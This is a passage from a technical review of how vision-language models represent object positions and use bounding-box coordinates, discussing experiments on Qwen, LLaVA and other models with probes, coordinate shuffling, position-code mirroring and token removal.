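Training helped the small models much as it had helped LXMERT. After 1,000 examples, their accuracy rose by 25 to 35 points, while probe results for the image encoder changed by less than one point, so the gain came from using information that was already there. The gain was also narrow. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was still at chance on rotation after training on 1,000 rotation examples. After training on the full mix, the same model gained 4.4 points on an outside benchmark of spatial questions, more than the retrained LXMERT gained on GQA.

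Researchers can test whether a model uses position information by changing that information inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes. *SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 open models and synthetic scenes of objects on a table. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100, probes for position scored 84 to 94, while the models' answers reached 51. The researchers then shifted the vectors of an object's image patches towards the average for a different answer. For questions about above and below, this produced the new answer about 37 points more often than a random change of the same size did.

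These models do use position, but less than the probe results suggest they could. Their answers also followed a simpler cue, namely which cube appeared higher in the picture. They were right 90.0% of the time when that cube was also the upper one and 34.8% of the time when it wasn't. Probe accuracy stayed between 81% and 96%.

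## Coordinates written as text: do models use the numbers?

LXMERT mixed its box coordinates into a vector as soon as they entered the network, but many current models read and write boxes as ordinary digits, so a researcher can change a number and check whether the answer changes. Scrambling the coordinates in fine-tuning examples has so far made almost no difference to spatial answers, but the boxes that models write after training depend heavily on the picture.

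### From three decimals to a scale of 0 to 1000

Several systems before Shikra added special tokens for coordinates, for instance 1,000 tokens for 1,000 positions. Chen and colleagues trained two small versions of Shikra on the same localisation data, one with extra tokens and one with ordinary digits. The version with digits scored higher on all eight test splits, by 0.4 to 3.1 points.

Models without this kind of training did badly. Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-13B, which could not write coordinates, which quarter of a picture contained a given object. It was right 26.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. Tumu and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Exploring Spatial Language Grounding Through Referring Expressions*, asked a LLaVA model for boxes around objects described by their surroundings. The model found 35.0% of the objects, compared with 70.9% for the detector Grounding DINO and 56.3%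 for a simpler detector that received only the object's name. Tumu and Kordjamshidi suggest that LLaVA lacked training on boxes.

Newer models mostly use whole numbers from 0 to 1000. *Knowledge to Sight* (2025) describes the conversion for Qwen2-VL, in which W and H are the picture's width and height in pixels:

x′ = 1000 · x / W
y′ = 1000 · y / H

Suppose a photograph is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and a mug's box runs from (431, 617) to (518, 724). Rounding to the nearest whole number gives:

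- left edge: 1000 · 431/1920 = 224.5, so 224
- top edge: 1000 · 617/1080 = 571.3, so 571
- right edge: 1000 · 518/1920 = 269.8, so 270
- bottom edge: 1000 · 724/1080 = 670.4, so 670

The model reads or writes [224, 571, 270, 670], where Shikra would use [0.224, 0.571, 0.270, 0.670]. Converting back to pixels gives a box from (430, 617) to (518, 724), so rounding moved one edge by a pixel. *OBB-PBD* (Song and Koh, 2026) converted the true boxes of vehicles in drone photographs to such a scale and back, and their average IoU with the originals was at least 0.98, so rounding can't explain why a model misses an object.

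A mix-up over coordinate conventions can reduce the IoU to 0 even when the model has located the mug almost perfectly. If a scoring program read [224, 571, 270, 670] as pixels, for example, it would place the box entirely to the left of the mug. Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection*, the documentation for Gemini, puts the vertical coordinate first, so Gemini would write the same box as [571, 224, 670, 270]. Because conventions differ, Hodan and colleagues prompt each model family for two-dimensional boxes in its own documented format.

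*Think Before You Locate* (2026) checks for this error on MedSG-Bench, a set of 9,630 questions about medical images that specify no coordinate scale. It scores the same answers from Qwen3.5 models twice, once as pixels and once on the scale of 0 to 1000. Even on the 0 to 1000 scale, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models averaged an IoU of only about 0.13, so a wrong scale was not the whole problem. One run returned a readable box for only 6,368 questions, and its score on tracking objects came largely from repeating the box given in the question, which a model can do without locating the object.

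### Correct and shuffled coordinates in training

Some models write reasoning and a line of code that crops a region of a picture, receive the enlarged crop as a new image, and then answer. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 such examples, once with the crops and once with a short placeholder sentence in place of every crop. The version that never saw a crop averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, and the version trained with crops averaged 69.8%. Shao and colleagues concluded that the useful part was the text written before the crop arrives, which they call the scaffold. But the original model averaged 73.9% on the same benchmarks when it answered directly without tools, and 60.8% in the step-by-step format, so the training improved only on the step-by-step score.

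The scaffold contains the coordinates of the region to crop. To find out whether they had to be right, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on three versions of the same 3,317 examples:

- *Correct*: the reasoning contained the real box coordinates of the objects.
- *Shuffled*: the coordinates came from other examples, so they had the right form but pointed to arbitrary places.
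- *None*: the reasoning described the objects in words only.

They then gave the models multiple-choice questions from HR-Bench-4K (small details in large images), MMStar (general questions about images) and the 2D and 3D parts of CV-Bench (relations, counting, depth and distance). For the main comparison, they trained the correct and shuffled versions three times each, with different random seeds.

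Averaged over the four benchmarks, the model scored 78.3% with correct coordinates, 78.6% with shuffled ones and 77.9% with none. Over 14,806 pairs of answers, the difference between correct and shuffled was −0.11 points, with a 90% interval from −0.74 to +0.51. The model gave the same answer with both 87.6% of the time. The result passes an equivalence test with a two-point margin, so correct coordinates helped very little, if at all.

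Shao and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,500 examples, and the model with correct coordinates scored 0.65 points lower than the one with shuffled coordinates. This test was weaker because only 2,193 of the examples contained a crop call to shuffle, so the rest were identical in both versions. They also used only one seed.

The main experiment has no condition in which coordinates were certain to affect the score. Shao and colleagues don't give the score of Qwen3-VL-8B before fine-tuning, and the version without coordinates came within a point of the other two, so fine-tuning on any of the three sets of examples may have barely changed the model. The model also had little to learn about boxes, since the released version had already scored 44.7 on the object detection benchmark ODinW-13 in Qwen's own tests. The 87.6% agreement lacks a baseline, because two runs with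 correct coordinates and different seeds would also disagree on some questions.

Shao and colleagues limit the finding to fine-tuning. They note that correct coordinates may well matter in pre-training, when a model first learns what the numbers refer to. Their experiment changed the training examples, not the coordinates the model wrote while answering, so it doesn't show whether the model's own boxes influenced its answers.

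A medical study, *S-Chain* (2025), also found that coordinates in training text had little influence. Models trained on such text often named the right anatomical structures, but their attention to the coordinates was weak and their reasoning was often incomplete or invented. As with LXMERT, attention weights alone don't show what determined the answer.

### What the scaffold contributes

Shao and colleagues also tested how much the scaffold (the first piece of reasoning and the crop code, without the crop or the final answer) reveals to another model. They asked Gemini-3-Flash the questions from 1,000 of the training examples, varying the inputs it received.

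| What Gemini-3-Flash received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question | 51.2% |
| Question and image | 73.5% |
| Question and scaffold | 73.1% |
| Question, image and scaffold | 79.4% |

The scaffold helped as much as the image, but this is weak evidence that Gemini-3-Flash used the coordinates. A model that had seen the image wrote the reasoning, which may describe what was there. Shao and colleagues checked for leaked answers and found the final answer in under 1% of the code blocks, but that check doesn't cover the reasoning text, where a description of the right object is more likely to appear. Without the image, Gemini-3-Flash can't see what is inside a given box, so it can use the coordinates only by comparing them with each other.

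In a second test, Shao and colleagues separated the reasoning from the code by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four versions of the 9,500 examples, all with placeholders instead of crops. One version, "skeleton only", kept the sequence of steps but had neither reasoning nor working code.

| Content of the training examples | V*Bench | HR-Bench-4K | CV-Bench 2D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and code | 76.96% | 71.50% | 70.93% | 73.13% |
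| Reasoning only | 67.02% | 72.12% | 59.81% | 66.32% |
| Code only | 64.92% | 65.50% | 55.08% | 61.83% |
| Skeleton only | 79.06% | 72.62% | 63.21% | 71.63% |

Removing the code lowered the average score by 6.8 points, and the score on V*Bench, a test of finding small objects, by nearly 10. Shao and colleagues take this to suggest that the model needs code to tie its reasoning to a place in the picture. But removing both the code and the reasoning lowered the average by only 1.5 points and raised the V*Bench score. They explain that this version learned nothing from its empty steps and fell back on answering directly, which the original model does well. If so, the versions that kept only the code or only the reasoning probably did badly because they had learned only part of the procedure. The code-only model, for instance, learned to request crops that never arrived, and Shao and colleagues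 say it behaved as if it had seen them. The loss from removing code is therefore poor evidence that the coordinates were useful.

The removal also affected more than coordinates, because it replaced all the code. More than three-quarters of the 9,500 examples contained no crop call, so any code they lost did something other than crop. The best sign that the full scaffold helps with spatial questions is its 7.7-point lead over the skeleton on the 2D part of CV-Bench, but that result comes from a single training run and doesn't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the words.

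Training on tool calls can make spatial answers less accurate. On V*Bench questions about relative position, the original model got 71.1% right in the step-by-step format, and the version trained with crops got 57.9%, although its overall V*Bench score rose by nearly 16 points.

### Model-made boxes that helped more than true ones

In an older experiment, *An Empirical Analysis on Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models*, Shiri, Guo and colleagues (2024) supplied the boxes in the prompt. They used GQA-spatial, which pairs each photograph with two captions that differ in a preposition, such as "left" and "right". They gave four models the photograph alone, then added either the annotated boxes or boxes that GPT-4o had drawn around the objects in the question. All these models are now several generations old.

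| Model | No boxes | True boxes | Boxes from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Vision | 56.30% | 71.91% | 81.67% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.75% | 63.13% | 74.78% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.43% | 31.09% | 48.20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.79% | 33.76% | 43.29% |

Shiri and colleagues were surprised that the model-made boxes helped more than the annotated ones, and suggested that the model-made boxes were varied and of high quality. Greater accuracy can't be the reason if the annotated boxes are the standard. GPT-4o may have chosen which objects to box after reading the question, so that its boxes also showed which objects mattered. Three of the models also scored far below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two captions. They may have tended to choose the wrong caption or answered in a form that the scoring didn't accept, and a longer prompt could have corrected either problem regardless of the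 numbers in it. A version with shuffled boxes would have separated these effects.

Their own benchmark, Spatial-Obj, shows more clearly when boxes help. With GPT-4o's boxes, GPT-4 Vision improved by 20.5 points on questions about one object and by 7.4 points on questions about two. On the two-object questions, written descriptions of the relations helped all four models more than boxes did, though the difference was small for GPT-4 Vision and MiniGPT-v2. With one object, the coordinates nearly give the answer, since a box that starts at 0.8 of the image width is on the right. With two, the model has to compare two sets of coordinates unless the relation is written out.

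### Quoting the evidence instead of writing a box

Sometimes a model can identify the right place in words but can't write its coordinates. In the *CiteVQA* (2026) benchmark, models answer questions about long documents and mark the paragraph, table or figure that supports each answer. In one reported case, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly but cited boxes that were blank or cut off part of the evidence.

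In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) compared two ways of marking evidence on 719 of the benchmark's questions. In one, the model wrote box coordinates, and in the other, it copied a sentence or table row word for word. A separate program divided every page into blocks, and a search tool matched each quotation to the block whose image resembled it most.

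When the six open models cited evidence by coordinates, they found at most 8.1% of the required evidence, counting a box as a hit at an IoU of 0.5. When they quoted it instead, they found 25.9% to 46.9%. The share of correct answers that came with wrong evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%, while answer quality hardly changed for five of the six models.

The quoting method benefited from the page blocks and the search tool, so Liu and colleagues added controls. In one, they replaced each box that a model wrote with the block it overlapped most. In another, they searched with the question alone, and in a third, with the question and the model's answer.

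| Evidence found | Boxes as written | Boxes moved to a block | Search: question | Search: question and answer | Search: quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 9.8% | 27.1% | 38.4% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3% | 5.0% | 27.6% | 37.4% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 32.5% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8% | 22.9% | 25.8% | 40.5% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3% | 6.5% | 29.1% | 41.8% | 29.9% |
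| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8% | 23.5% | 27.3% | 42.8% | 44.5% |

Searching with the question alone, with the model supplying only the number of blocks to return, scored higher than every model's coordinates. A large part of the gain therefore came from the search tool. Quotations added less than three points to the question-only score for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They added 13 to 19 points for three other models, which shows that these models could point to the right evidence in words but not in numbers. These models often used words even when told to give coordinates. Qwen3-VL-30B wrote a readable box in only 33.1% of its responses, and in many of the rest it described the location by page number, section title or table name.

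The coordinate format isn't the obstacle for every model. Gemini-3.1-Pro reportedly finds 68.9% of the evidence by writing coordinates, and Liu and colleagues conclude that open models haven't learned the format for documents. A model that scores near zero on boxes may therefore still know roughly where the evidence is. But the search tool returns a block for every quotation, even an invented one, so a plausible region doesn't prove that the model read the text there.

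### Boxes that depend on the picture

Researchers can test whether a model takes its box coordinates from the image by giving it the wrong image. Song and Koh did this with a three-billion-parameter model they had trained to locate vehicles in drone photographs from descriptions such as "the bottom-most car". They measured overlap with a version of IoU for tilted boxes.

| Input | Average overlap |
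|---|---|
| Matching photograph and description | 0.303 |
| Photograph from another question | 0.006 |
| Description from another question | 0.044 |

Some of the 0.006 arose because the shuffling gave about 1% of questions their own photograph again. Without those questions, the score was about 0.003, the same as for a program that always predicts the average box. The model clearly used both the image and the description, but it located objects only moderately well. In crowded scenes it often drew a good box around a neighbouring car instead of the one described.

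The check was worth making because an error in the original code had cut the coordinate positions off from the image and the description during training. In one example, the first coordinate position could attend to only 7 of the 894 tokens before it, none of them from the image or the description. The training loss still fell as usual, presumably because the model was learning a layout prior, meaning where vehicles tend to be and how large they are. Neither the loss curve nor the well-formed boxes would have revealed the problem.

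A wrong box can also contain real information about position. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,200 items from RefCOCOg, a set of photographs with descriptions of single objects. Of the boxes that missed the described object almost completely, 72.6% surrounded another annotated object, so the models had mostly located a real object but chosen the wrong one.

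The probability that a model gives to its own digits predicts such errors poorly. It separated right boxes from wrong ones with a score of 0.612 to 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's internal state just before the first digit, the box that the model was about to write. In three models, only 39% to 47% of the probe's boxes matched the true box at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 85% to 88% of the written ones. But when the probe's box and the written box disagreed widely, the model had often boxed the wrong object. With a fifth of the answers set aside for review, adding this disagreement to another error detector raised the share of wrong-object boxes caught from 50.5% to 60.7%, but the share of all errors caught only from 51.8% to 52.4%.

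So a rough position exists before the model writes any digits, and the digits add precision. Whether a spatial answer needs that precision is a separate question about the model's internal layers. Some systems need it because another program reads the box. *GenSeg-R1* (2026), for example, passes the box and a point inside it to a segmentation model, which outlines the object. If those numbers are wrong, the outline will be wrong, even if the accompanying sentence is good.

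Coordinates also helped in an early test of reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained three small versions of Shikra on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The version that answered directly got 88.07% right, the one that reasoned in words first got 80.68%, and the one that wrote each object's centre point as it reasoned got 93.97%. These models had no earlier training on boxes, and Shao and colleagues expect correct coordinates to matter in that case. Chen and colleagues did not train a version with shuffled points, so part of the gain could come from having to deal with the objects one at a time.

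### Changing a number while the model is still writing

Models tend to answer correctly more often when they describe the scene correctly. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5-8B got 51.1% of answers right when the image supported every spatial claim in its reasoning, and 34.4% when the image contradicted at least one. This doesn't show that the model based its answers on those claims, because a cluttered photograph makes both harder to get right.

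*Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026) introduces a more direct test for models that write coordinates as they reason. It replaces each coordinate with a random one as soon as the model writes it, so the model generates the rest of its response from the altered number. If researchers changed the coordinates only after the model had finished reasoning, it could copy its answer from a conclusion it had already written, such as "A is to the left of B." The test averages 20 responses per question to measure how much the change reduces accuracy.

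If random coordinates lower accuracy, the model may have used the position, or the nonsense in its reasoning may have confused it. Swapping the two objects' boxes would be more informative. One V*Bench question that Shao and colleagues show asks whether a telephone is to the left or right of a lamp. Suppose the model writes [150, 400, 250, 500] for the telephone and [600, 300, 700, 550] for the lamp. The horizontal centres are 200 and 650, so the telephone is on the left. After a swap, a model that relies on the numbers should answer "right". Moving both original boxes 100 units to the right gives centres of 300 and 750, so the answer should still be "left".

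| Answer after the swap | Answer after moving both boxes | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The model compares the written positions |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The answer comes from the image, a prior or an earlier decision |
| Changes | Changes | The alteration itself disturbs the model |

In the second row, the numbers don't affect the model's answer to that question, which isn't necessarily a fault. A model that can see the telephone on the left is right to disregard box coordinates that place it elsewhere. Repeating the swap with the image hidden would show whether the model can work out the relation from the digits.

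Fine-tuning experiments like the one on Qwen3-VL-8B need a different control, with questions that a model can't answer without the box. Mani and colleagues' questions about one of two similar objects would work, because only the point or box, written as text, would identify the object. Shuffling the coordinates across training examples should then lower the score. If it didn't, the experiment would be too insensitive to show that coordinates are unimportant for other questions.

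## From image patches to a spatial answer inside current models

A model that writes a bounding box has a rough position for the object before it writes the first digit, and a spatial answer may need no more precision than that. To see how much it needs, we can follow a photograph of a mug to the left of a plate through a patch-based model, from the grid of patches to the word "left".

### A mug and a plate on a 24 × 24 grid

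LLaVA-1.5 numbers the photograph's 24 × 24 patches row by row, which engineers call raster order. Counting rows and columns from 0:

index = row × 24 + column

If the middle of the mug is in row 12, column 4, and the middle of the plate is in row 12, column 18, the mug's patch is number 12 × 24 + 4 = 292 and the plate's is number 306, 14 places later.

A gap of 14 steps doesn't always mean "to the right", though. Patch 320 also comes 14 steps after patch 306, but it lies in row 13, column 8, which is one row down and ten columns to the left. To tell these cases apart, a network needs the column where the gap starts as well as the gap itself.

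The encoder adds a learned position vector eₙ to patch number n, and this vector provides the patch's position. Every picture has the same grid, so patch 292 is always at row 12, column 4, and training can store that row and column in e₂₉₂. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that LLaVA's 576 position vectors form distinct rows and columns when projected onto a plane.

The encoder's layers then let the patches exchange information, and the connecting network passes the results to the language model, followed by the question. By that point, the token for patch 292 can contain information about the plate and the patch's position in the grid, as well as about the patch itself. Several of the experiments below change the tokens only after this mixing.

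### Rotary encoding in one and two dimensions

The language model adds its own position code, usually the rotary encoding (RoPE). If we write each pair of numbers in a query q and a key k as one complex number, the score between a token at place m and a token at place n is

score = Re[ q k* e^{i(m − n)θ} ]

where k* is the complex conjugate of k, θ is the angle per step, and Re takes the real part. Suppose q and k have length 1, q is 0.5 radians ahead of k, and θ is 0.1. The score is then cos(0.5 + 0.1(m − n)). For the patch on the right, n = m + 1 and the score is cos 0.4 = 0.92. For the patch on the left, it is cos 0.6 = 0.83, so the network can distinguish the two directions. For the patch below, n = m + 24 and the score is cos(−1.9) = −0.32, although that patch is just as close as the other two.

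The two-dimensional version gives each patch a column x and a row y, and uses separate pairs of numbers for each:

score = Re[ qˣ kˣ* e^{i(xₐ − x_b)θ} + qʸ kʸ* e^{i(yₐ − y_b)θ} ]

With the same numbers in both parts, the patch on the right and the patch below each score 0.92 + 0.88 = 1.80, so equal distances now give equal scores. A trained model has different queries for the two parts, so it can treat rows and columns differently.

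Qwen2.5-VL uses a two-dimensional position code in its vision encoder. For two objects, Liu and colleagues averaged each one's tokens and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction vector. The vectors for left, right, in front and behind had a regular geometry, which broke down when the researchers removed the two-dimensional code.

The language model in Qwen2.5-VL also encodes width, but very weakly. Real models use many values of θ, and according to Cui and colleagues, this one assigns width to the smallest, at most 0.000178 radians per column. Across an image 36 tokens wide, the angle differs by at most about 0.0062 radians, which has a cosine of 0.99998. If the model can tell left from right, it probably gets that information from somewhere else.

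### Shuffling the visual tokens

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of visual tokens affects LLaVA-1.5 7B. They ran each picture through the encoder and the connecting network as usual, then shuffled the resulting tokens before giving them to the language model.

| Benchmark | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions about images) | 78.2% | 77.35% |
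| POPE (whether an object is present) | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| GQA (questions about scenes) | 61.36% | 58.62% |
| CV-Bench 2D (relations and counting) | 56.59% | 56.26% |

Qi and colleagues also averaged the 576 tokens into 256, 64, 16 or a single one, retraining the model each time. Performance fell by at most 8.5%, even with one token. They conclude that the model treats the picture largely as a "bag of tokens" whose order hardly matters, but add that the benchmarks may not test spatial reasoning well.

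The shuffle shows less than that about position in general. It scrambles the order after the encoder has added eₙ to each patch, so a token that moves from place 292 to place 17 can still carry information that it came from row 12, column 4. Most of these questions also don't need the layout. In *Where's the Chicken?* (Pyo and Chiang, 2026), Qwen3-VL gave nearly the same caption after a shuffle, but a caption that lists a chick and a bonnet would be the same wherever they were. On harder material, Cui and colleagues cite a finding that shuffling sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic benchmark without semantic shortcuts.

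Qi and colleagues explain the small losses by the size of the vectors. On 5,000 COCO images, visual tokens entering the language model had lengths of roughly 10 to 1,000, compared with 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. If queries and keys grow in proportion, visual tokens would get far higher attention scores than text and would take nearly all the attention. To keep producing sensible text, training has to push those scores down, which leaves each visual token with a small attention weight α. The response of that weight to a change in the position angle φ is

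∂α/∂φ = α (∂s/∂φ − Σₖ αₖ ∂sₖ/∂φ)

where s is the token's own score and the sum runs over all tokens. A small α makes the whole expression small, so the position code has little effect.

The formula is right, but the same factor α appears in the response to anything that changes the score, including what the patch shows. The argument therefore predicts weak use of the picture as a whole, and it doesn't explain why a model can recognise a mug and a plate but mix up their places. Its starting assumption is also doubtful, because LLaVA's language model rescales every vector before computing queries and keys, so a long input vector doesn't necessarily produce a long key. Length may still matter because each layer adds its result to the vector, and an addition of a given size changes a long vector less than a short one. Retraining with shorter visual tokens raised the CV-Bench score by 3.3 points,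 so length seems to have some effect, whatever the mechanism.

### Mirroring the position code and leaving the pixels alone

Cui and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the encoder's code. They kept every pixel in place but gave each patch the code of its mirror-image column, so in a grid W columns wide, column w gets the code of column W − 1 − w. In the 24-column example, the mug in column 4 gets the code for column 19, and the plate in column 18 gets the code for column 5. If the model relies on the code, it should now answer as if someone had flipped the photograph left to right.

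The table gives results on the 383 left-right questions in CV-Bench. The last three rows cover only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original picture and an actual flipped copy.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the flipped picture, no edit | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Same answer as for the flipped picture, encoder's column code mirrored | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
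| Left-right answers that change, encoder's column code mirrored | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Left-right answers that change, language model's column code mirrored | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Up-down answers that change, encoder's column code mirrored | 5.1% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

Mirroring the order in which the tokens enter the language model also changed at most 2.9% of left-right answers. The test of the language model's code is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because its angles hardly change. In InternVL3-2B, the same edit changed the angles by 0.32 radians on average, but nearly all the answers stayed the same.

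These questions have only two options, so anything that confuses the model enough will flip many answers. Shifting the code by half the grid flipped 78% to 84% of them. To separate confusion from the effect of direction, Cui and colleagues scrambled the columns at random. Scrambles that kept the two objects in order changed 19% to 50% of the answers, while scrambles that reversed their order changed 60% to 74%. The answers therefore follow the order of the objects in the encoder's code, but part of the mirror's effect comes from confusing the model.

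Removing the column code from the encoder lowered left-right accuracy in three models to between 48.0% and 50.1%, about what guessing would give. Up-down accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points. Without the encoder's column code, mirroring the language model's order and column code together still flipped about 30% of the few answers that had stayed reliable, so the language model may have a weak left-right signal of its own.

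*From Bias to Balance* (2025) instead attributes the trouble to the language model's position codes, which give image tokens in different places unequal influence. It places the same key content at different spots in an image and finds that models often give inconsistent answers. It also reports that the encoder recognises the content wherever it is. These results are compatible, because the language model's position codes can affect how much weight a patch gets without being the source of "left" and "right".

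### Where attention goes in right and wrong answers

The language model still has to retrieve the information from the image tokens. *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured the attention of LLaVA-1.5 as it began to answer questions about Kamath and colleagues' photographs of paired objects. Image tokens made up 88.3% of the input but received 10.7% of the attention, so an average text token got about 60 times as much as an average image token. Language models tend to give a lot of attention to the first token of an input, whatever it is, so this imbalance isn't entirely due to how the model handles images.

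Adding attention evenly across the image didn't help. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.7% on photographs of a small object with a piece of furniture, and from 73.1% to 70.9% on pairs of small objects.

The location of the attention was more informative. Chen and colleagues used an object detector to draw boxes around the objects in the question and measured how well the attention map matched them. The model attended mostly to these objects when it answered correctly, but when it answered incorrectly it gave too little attention to the correct object or attended to irrelevant ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the overlap's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones was 0.52 in the first of the 32 layers, 0.95 in layer 17 and 0.77 in the last.

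The 0.95 is hard to interpret because the overlap score could partly reflect which relation the photograph shows. LLaVA-1.5 was much better at "left" and "right" than at "on" and "under". In the photographs with furniture, each pair of objects appears in all four arrangements, and the model never got all four correct. At 60.3% accuracy, errors spread at random would have left about 13% of these sets fully correct (0.603⁴ = 0.13), so the errors must have been concentrated in certain relations. The relation also affects how the boxes lie. A mug under a table is probably inside the table's box, while a mug to the left of it is outside. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within one relation would settle whether the relation affects the score.

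Attention probably influences the answer to some extent, because adjusting it while the model was answering raised accuracy on some of these sets. The experiments cover only LLaVA models from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show where newer models direct attention.

### Removing an object's tokens

Liu and colleagues asked whether a model has to locate two objects precisely before it can say how they are spatially related. They used 614 of Kamath and colleagues' photographs, leaving out those showing "on" and "under". In 206 of them, a small object is to the left or right of a table, chair or armchair. In the other 408, one household object is to the left or right of another, in front of it or behind it. In every photograph, they drew a box and an exact outline around the target object and around the landmark.

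In the localisation task, the models gave a bounding box for each object, and their score was the success rate averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the relation task, they chose among four relations, so random guessing would score 25%.

The researchers then replaced the visual tokens covering one object with a single average token computed from the ImageNet photo collection. They did this after the encoder and the connecting network, just before the language model. They shrank the replaced area by one token on every side in some runs and widened it by one in others. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

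| Replaced tokens | Share of image | Localisation of that object | Relation accuracy | Relation accuracy, random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% (target), 86.6% (landmark) | 96.1% | |
| Target, shrunk outline | 2.2% | 84.6% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Target, exact outline | 4.2% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Target, widened outline | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| Landmark, shrunk outline | 3.3% | 88.6% | 96.4% | 95.9% |
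| Landmark, exact outline | 6.5% | 25.6% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Landmark, widened outline | 10.2% | 4.3% | 92.8% | 95.1% |

With the target's tokens removed, the model could hardly draw a box around the target, but it answered only eight fewer of the 614 relation questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that models need to ground the objects but not localise them precisely.

The result with the shrunk outline suggests that localisation depends mostly on the tokens along an object's edges, although they write that it depends on evidence from inside the object. Replacing only the inner tokens left localisation at 84.6%, and it collapsed only when the outer ring was replaced too. This makes sense because box coordinates describe edges.

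### How far the inference holds

The results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model can't support the conclusion. LLaVA-1.5 7B started at 24.8% on the relation task, which is about chance, so removing its tokens could hardly lower its accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 can do the task to some extent, since Chen and colleagues got 60.3% and 73.1% from it on the full sets when it answered in words. The prompt or the answer format may therefore have caused the low score. The 13-billion-parameter version is more useful but started at only 40.2%. Of the three models, only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which started at 96.1%, was accurate enough for a large drop to be possible.

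The localisation score is also stricter than the relation score. A box for the mug can fail all three IoU thresholds and still lie well to the left of the plate, so a model that scores 19.6% on localisation can have a good deal of usable position information.

The most important gap is that replacing a token after the encoder doesn't remove the object from the picture. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made pictures of three objects in a row and trained probes on the visual tokens that the language model receives to predict whether a token belonged to the first, second or third object. The probes were nearly perfect on new pictures. On background tokens, their predictions formed strips that lined up with the objects. So the tokens around an object may contain information about its position that the language model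 can use when the object's own tokens are missing.

The results with widened outlines fit this explanation. Removing one more ring around the target eliminated 39 correct answers instead of eight, and accuracy fell 4.8 points below the random control. A patch of identical average tokens may also reveal the object, because its shape and position match the object's.

A stricter test would remove the mug from the photograph before the encoder processes it. Liu and colleagues made such pictures with a program that fills in the missing background, and used them to check that the models had detected the objects. Comparing relation accuracy on those pictures with accuracy after token replacement would show how much information about the mug the encoder had already spread to neighbouring tokens.

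### From position to relation, layer by layer

Liu and colleagues also looked at which layers of the language model contain each kind of information. They trained probes on 50,000 ImageNet pictures to predict each visual token's row and column from its vector. Accuracy peaked in layer 10 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 12 for LLaVA-1.5 13B and layer 14 for LLaVA-1.5 7B, then declined. To track how the answer develops, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's vectors to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL stayed near chance in the early layers, rose sharply after layer 19 and reached about 97% in the last layer.

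The order is plausible, but the two methods detect different things. The probes test whether a token encodes its own position in the grid, which is a much easier question than where the mug is. The logit lens detects a relation only once the model has put it in the form of an answer, so it would miss a relation that exists earlier in another form.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues provide better evidence for a similar sequence from an experiment with two runs of Qwen2-VL-7B. In the first run, the picture showed three coloured squares and the question asked for the colour of a square to one side of another. The second run used other colours and a question about a different square. The researchers copied the vector at the last word of the question from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

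- Up to layer 19, the copy had no effect.
- In layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour in the first picture that stood in the *place* the second question asked about.
- From layer 23 on, it named the colour from the second picture.

In layers 20 to 22, the last word contained something like "the third square", and the colour appeared later. The model used the position to look up its answer, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

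Liu and colleagues tested which layers use information from the objects' tokens by blocking attention to those tokens from the words after the image, four layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, localisation fell most when they blocked layers 16 to 19, while relation accuracy stayed fairly stable. In Qwen2.5-VL, localisation was most sensitive to blocking in layers 16 to 23, and relation accuracy also fell when they blocked several early and middle groups. Blocking all layers at once caused the largest losses on both tasks, and these exceeded the losses from blocking random tokens.

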